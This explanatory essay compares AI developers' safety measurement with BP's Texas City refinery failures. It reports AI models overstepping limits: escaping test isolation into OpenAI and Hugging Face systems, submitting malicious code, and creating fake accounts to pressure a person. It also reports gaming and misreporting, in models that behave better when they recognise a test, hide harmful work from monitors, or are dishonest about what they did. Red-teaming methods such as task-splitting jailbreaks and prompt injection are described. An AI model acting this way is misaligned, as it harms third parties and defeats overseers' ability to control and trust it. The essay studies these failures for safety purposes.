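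A recent incident shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it described replaying the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

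The institute also told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. So a mistaken belief that no real person was involved doesn't seem to explain the original behaviour very well.

Developers can't tell how often a model recognises a test just by counting how often it mentions one, because it may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and behaved well. The translation described the conversation as a graded exercise, although neither the user nor the model had mentioned grading. In other cases, the translation suggested that the model had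 recognised that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and had complied anyway. Because recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, developers can't correct the scores by a fixed amount.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, similarly warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. In capability tests, the worry is that a model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic looked for signs of this in 800 transcripts from its biology and cybersecurity tests and found none that would have affected the results.

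### Tests of safeguards

If a model is capable of something dangerous, safety depends on the barriers around it. Developers hire outsiders to try to break them. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working code that exploits known software flaws. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers divided the job into harmless-looking pieces, got Fable 5.1 to do some of them, and used a weaker model to help turn the results into a working attack.

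Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without help from Fable 5.1, which would make these cases less worrying. The cases still show that testing one model at a time leaves a gap, because an attacker can use several.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Another company, Gray Swan, tests prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an AI model that reads it. Its usual automated attacker succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. A stronger version succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against the same model on the same tasks, or 13 per cent with an extra layer of protection. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well prepared because it had practised on the test tasks, but a determined attacker might also prepare well.

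When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker went through that older model, so one safeguard had weakened another. A company that tested the two safeguards separately could have missed this.

Developers also test whether a monitor would catch a model that was working against them. In one test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful task secretly while doing ordinary software work, with another AI model watching. It succeeded without detection in up to 22 per cent of attempts, the highest rate of any model Anthropic has released. In that setting it completed about half of the harmful tasks, so the monitor missed roughly two in five of the completed ones. Because the model was following instructions, the test measures its ability to hide harmful work but not how likely it is to choose to do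 so.

Developers can measure how often a safeguard catches harmless requests more easily than how much harm it prevents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce these mistakes, but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

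The cut may well have been right, since blocking a harmless question helps nobody. But scientists can complain when their questions are blocked, while a dangerous request that gets through may go unnoticed, so a company that relied only on the numbers it could collect would tend to loosen its safeguards too far.

### Outside ratings

Almost all of these figures come from the developers themselves or from testers they have engaged. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the companies' testing procedures and governance are often so opaque that outsiders can't verify safety claims. Anthropic gives more detail than most of this criticism suggests, but it says it can't describe two further observations by outside testers without their permission.

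The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as humans. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in 2025 and gave none of them better than "weak". Anthropic scored highest, with 35 per cent.

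These grades mostly measure what companies disclose and promise. A company can raise its grade by publishing a better policy, whether or not its models become safer. Both organisations also already thought that catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The finding that four companies reported no substantive tests of this kind is more useful, because anyone can check it against what the companies published. It also means that Anthropic, despite the problems with its tests, does unusually many of them.

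### Incident reports

Incident reports could eventually provide something closer to a count of real events. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
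- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these covers a near miss. This law would not require a developer to report the theft of a powerful model if nobody had yet been hurt. It also would not cover most of what outside testers have found, because that happened in tests and hurt nobody.

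The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. One person's death can count as a serious incident, so if a chatbot contributed to a suicide, the developer might have to report it in the EU but not under the California law.

Both sets of rules are too new to have produced useful statistics. California will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027, so the public may not learn which company had an incident.

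### Which harms do developers neglect?

Some critics think the harms being neglected are everyday ones. In a 2023 statement, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that attention to hypothetical future dangers distracts from harm that AI companies are already causing. Their examples included worker exploitation, the use of people's data without consent, and the spread of synthetic media.

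The September system card partly supports them. Anthropic devotes 31 pages to its catastrophic risk thresholds and 49 to alignment, but only 18 to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections. It gives one paragraph, with no figures, to the workers who help train and test its models. Tests of a model's answers can't detect harm to these workers, because that harm comes from how the company makes the model.

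Page counts are a crude measure, and catastrophic risks may need more explanation because the tests are less familiar. But the counts make it hard to argue that Anthropic, at least, has fewer measures of catastrophic risk than of other risks. Catastrophic risk may have been under-measured in this way at the four companies that the Future of Life Institute judged in 2025 to have reported no substantive tests.

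The measures also influence decisions. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, and blocks some paying customers from using it as they wish, because of its concern about biology and cybersecurity. The influence is less predictable than for everyday harms. The company rewrote the model's instructions after staff found that Fable 5.1 accepted self-harm as a way of coping, but nobody outside the company could say what should follow when the estimated time saved in a biology exercise rose from 8.4 to 15 days.

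The main weakness of these tests is validity, meaning how well their results predict real harm. Developers could already check their self-harm tests against what happens to real users, because millions of people have conversations about self-harm with their models. They publish very little of this evidence, so critics are right that everyday harms are less well measured than people might infer from the high scores. There are no such outcomes for a new biological weapon or a loss of control, and the closest substitutes are small trials, expert opinion and simulations that a model may recognise as tests.

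## How far the comparison between BP and AI developers holds

Several writers have compared AI developers with older hazardous industries, but they usually cite the Challenger space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant rather than BP. Together, they cover most of the points in the argument that AI companies are repeating BP's mistakes.

### Who has made the comparison

A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, an oil company like BP, wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

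The essay distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. AI developers have tests that tempt a model to deceive, and failing one reveals a problem. The engineer fears that if developers then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to conceal the behaviour, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

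In the *Organizational Risks* chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued that training a model to satisfy users makes it less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety, but also more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. They wanted companies to measure safety relative to capability. Their argument goes further than the criticism of BP, since preventing falls does not make a refinery more likely to explode. But developers make their models more capable in many other ways, so this kind of training may add little to the risk.

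*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger accident. The phrase describes how people come to accept a departure from safety norms because it has not yet caused a disaster, much as operators at Texas City may have got used to overfilling the tower. The paper argues that every model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI companies treat benchmark scores as if they measured safety, and that company goals reward releases and growth.

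*Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, an article in a process safety newsletter, makes a comparison closer to BP's case. It compares badly aligned AI with accidents at refineries and on offshore platforms, which often happen as side effects of pursuing production and lower costs.

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts key risk indicators from older industries. These measures show when a risk is approaching the limit a company has set, and the framework pairs them with measures of how well the safeguards work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still make limited use of established risk management.

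The argument about BP has three steps. Frequent harms give a company feedback, managers attach targets and rewards to whatever they can count, and people then take good figures as a sign that the whole operation is safe. Texas City provides evidence for all three, but the evidence from AI companies is less complete.

### Feedback from small failures

AI companies get far more feedback about everyday harms than about catastrophic risks. But in 2026 they also had a series of incidents relevant to loss of control.

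The best known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in their own tests, and that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

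These incidents are the closest AI equivalent to a loss of containment. OpenAI took the Hugging Face incident more seriously than BP took earlier releases from its Texas City vent, most of which BP never investigated as safety incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

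Developers therefore have some feedback on loss of control, more than they had a few years ago. They have nothing similar for biological weapons, because an attacker who gets useful help from a model has strong reason to hide it.

### What developers reward

There is little evidence about how AI companies pay their executives. Without details of what their bonuses depend on, it is a guess that AI executives, like BP's refinery managers, lose nothing when catastrophic risk goes up. BP publishes its bonus formula, but private companies don't have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and US rules generally require companies that do this to disclose what they pay their top executives.

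More is known about what affects a launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, uses capability thresholds like Anthropic's. In September the company said that its new model GPT-6 Astra was the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that cared only about everyday harms would probably not accept that overhead.

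Competition, however, gives AI developers a reason to loosen their safeguards. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, the change would resemble BP's decision to break up Amoco's central process safety group.

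There is evidence that AI companies face pressure to release models quickly, similar to the cost and schedule pressure at BP. But no good evidence supports the more specific claim that they reward their staff for low rates of everyday harm and ignore other harms.

### Reading good scores as safety

BP took a falling injury rate as a sign that its refineries were unlikely to explode. Anthropic and OpenAI assess catastrophic risks with separate tests, so they don't make the equivalent argument that a model can't help build a weapon because it rarely gives bad advice about drugs.

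AI developers could still make a subtler version of the mistake, by letting a good score on one measure of catastrophic risk distract them from a bad score on another. GPT-6 Astra is an example of how two such scores can differ. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests in which a model facing a very hard task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

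However, developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, to catch misbehaviour. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that such monitoring had become harder with Astra, which has more control over what it writes there and can sometimes evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. The model seemed to misbehave less, but one barrier against misbehaviour had weakened. OpenAI disclosed both facts, so the company wasn't fooling itself, but a reader who saw only the 56 and the zero would get an overly optimistic picture.

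OpenAI also found that passing its tests was not enough when staff using a new long-running model inside the company saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". BP's executives did not draw a similar lesson from the three deaths at Texas City in 2004.

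### Where AI differs from a refinery

Engineers understand why refineries explode. They can measure how thin a pipe has worn, calculate the pressure that would burst it and look up how often similar pipes have failed. The former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that a well-run refinery does not routinely accept any single hazard with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person.

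For AI, MIRI's essay can only cite a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. As the engineer recognises, the two figures are not directly comparable. The refinery figure covers one hazard for one year, while the survey covers a whole field over a much longer period. The survey figure is also based on opinion, not past cases.

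The engineer also complained that no major AI company had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic has since rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", but nobody can check whether "low" is above or below 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky an activity is. OpenAI admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

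AI developers are also better placed than BP because small and large AI failures may have the same cause, whereas a worker's fall from a ladder reveals almost nothing about corrosion inside a pipe. For example, Anthropic found training tasks that rewarded its models for guessing passwords, a habit that could do little harm in a test but a great deal in a bank's computer system. OpenAI reports that when its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. This is some evidence against the fear that training a model on such tests only teaches it to hide unsafe behavior.

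The number of small violations might still not predict the worst cases. Unlike a leaking pipe, a model that was deliberately working against its developer would have a reason to avoid small violations that might expose it, so a low count could mean either that the model was safe or that it was being careful.

AI companies also talk about catastrophe far more than BP did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI says it supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Barkett and colleagues accept that the field is much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough while the commercial pressure remains. Managers at Texas City had written down before the explosion that someone was likely to die, which supports that doubt.

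A company's stated concern about safety doesn't determine what it does, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they take catastrophic risk seriously. In August OpenAI paused some of its work over safety, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Each company may have been right about its own models.

Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether changes to a company's safety policy follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or moves by competitors, which would indicate drift. OpenAI's revisions include one of each kind, since the 2025 clause was about rivals and the 2026 rewrite came after a security breach. Showing a pattern would take many more revisions, from several companies.

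Kroll and colleagues would object to much of this comparison. They reject the idea of risk from AI itself and think that speculation about future systems distracts from how people use existing ones. They are right that a model's test scores can't show that everything built around it is safe, and BP's accidents stemmed from budgets, staffing and contracts as well as equipment. But the Hugging Face incident actually happened, and it combined a model's behaviour with weak controls, which is just the combination that someone following their approach would look for.

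### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was more often dishonest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

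At Texas City, managers knew the tower's level gauge was faulty but let the start-up go ahead. After a bad test result, OpenAI cancelled a launch that was days or weeks away, while it was preparing to sell shares. The cancellation is good evidence against the claim by Kroll and colleagues that safety reviews at AI companies have no veto power, at least for OpenAI on this occasion.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the model is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. An AI agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI also planned to move on to models it expected to be even more capable, so cancelling this one gave up little progress. A harder test would be whether a developer would hold back a model that customers loved but that had, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

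Outsiders can't tell how often developers release a model despite concerns like these, because a cancelled release makes the news but doubts about a model that is released may never become public. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case, which could mean that most models are good enough or that developers override most warnings. No one can know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done any harm.

The reported comparison with the previous model is a good way to notice that something has gone wrong in training, but a company that relied on it alone would approve a dangerous model as long as the last one was equally dangerous.

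Keeping a model from the public also does not restrict its use inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. That test may matter more than the cancelled launch if the main danger comes from the company's own agents.

### What an AI version of tiered indicators could count

The oil industry's four tiers run from serious releases down to the condition of the safeguards. A similar scheme for AI agents that exceed their authority might look like this:

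| Tier | What developers would count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised actions that do serious harm | An agent breaks into another company's systems and disables them |
| 2 | Unauthorised actions with lesser consequences | An agent escapes from a test into its developer's research systems |
| 3 | Attempts that a safeguard stops | A monitor halts an agent that is trying to use a stolen password |
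| 4 | The condition of the safeguards | The share of deliberately planted violations that the monitor catches |

Developers would also have to report how much work their agents did. The UK institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, but readers can't tell which company's models are safer without knowing how many tests each model took. Data on how much work agents do should exist, since AI News reports that OpenAI uses a monitor to review tens of millions of interactions with its agents.

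Suppose that a developer collects these figures in two successive quarters. All the numbers are made up.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 20 million | 40 million |
| Attempts stopped (Tier 3) | 400 | 480 |
| Attempts stopped per million tasks | 20 | 12 |
| Planted violations caught (Tier 4) | 80% | 60% |
| Estimated attempts missed | 100 | 320 |

The last row comes from this formula:

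attempts missed = (attempts stopped ÷ share caught) − attempts stopped

The monitor has got worse while the agents are doing twice as much work, and more than three times as many attempts are getting through. A manager who looked only at the rate of stopped attempts would see a 40 per cent improvement, and would get a larger bonus if it depended on the Tier 3 rate alone.

The estimate is accurate only if the monitor catches real attempts at the same rate as planted violations. If real attempts are harder to spot and the monitor catches only 30 per cent of them in the second quarter, it misses 1,120 rather than 320. The estimate would be even less reliable if the model recognised planted violations as tests.

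The count also doesn't measure how close the company is to a catastrophe. An oil company can use past accidents to estimate how often a serious leak ends in an explosion, but nobody knows how often a missed attempt by an AI agent would end in disaster. That chance probably rises as models become more capable, so the risk could grow even if the count stays steady. Developers could partly account for this by publishing the count alongside the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues' advice implies.

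The risk from biological weapons would need separate indicators, such as how often outside testers get past a model's biology safeguards. A count of unauthorised actions, like a count of leaks, depends on the definition used, so an outside auditor would need to set the definition, plant test violations and read a sample of the logs.
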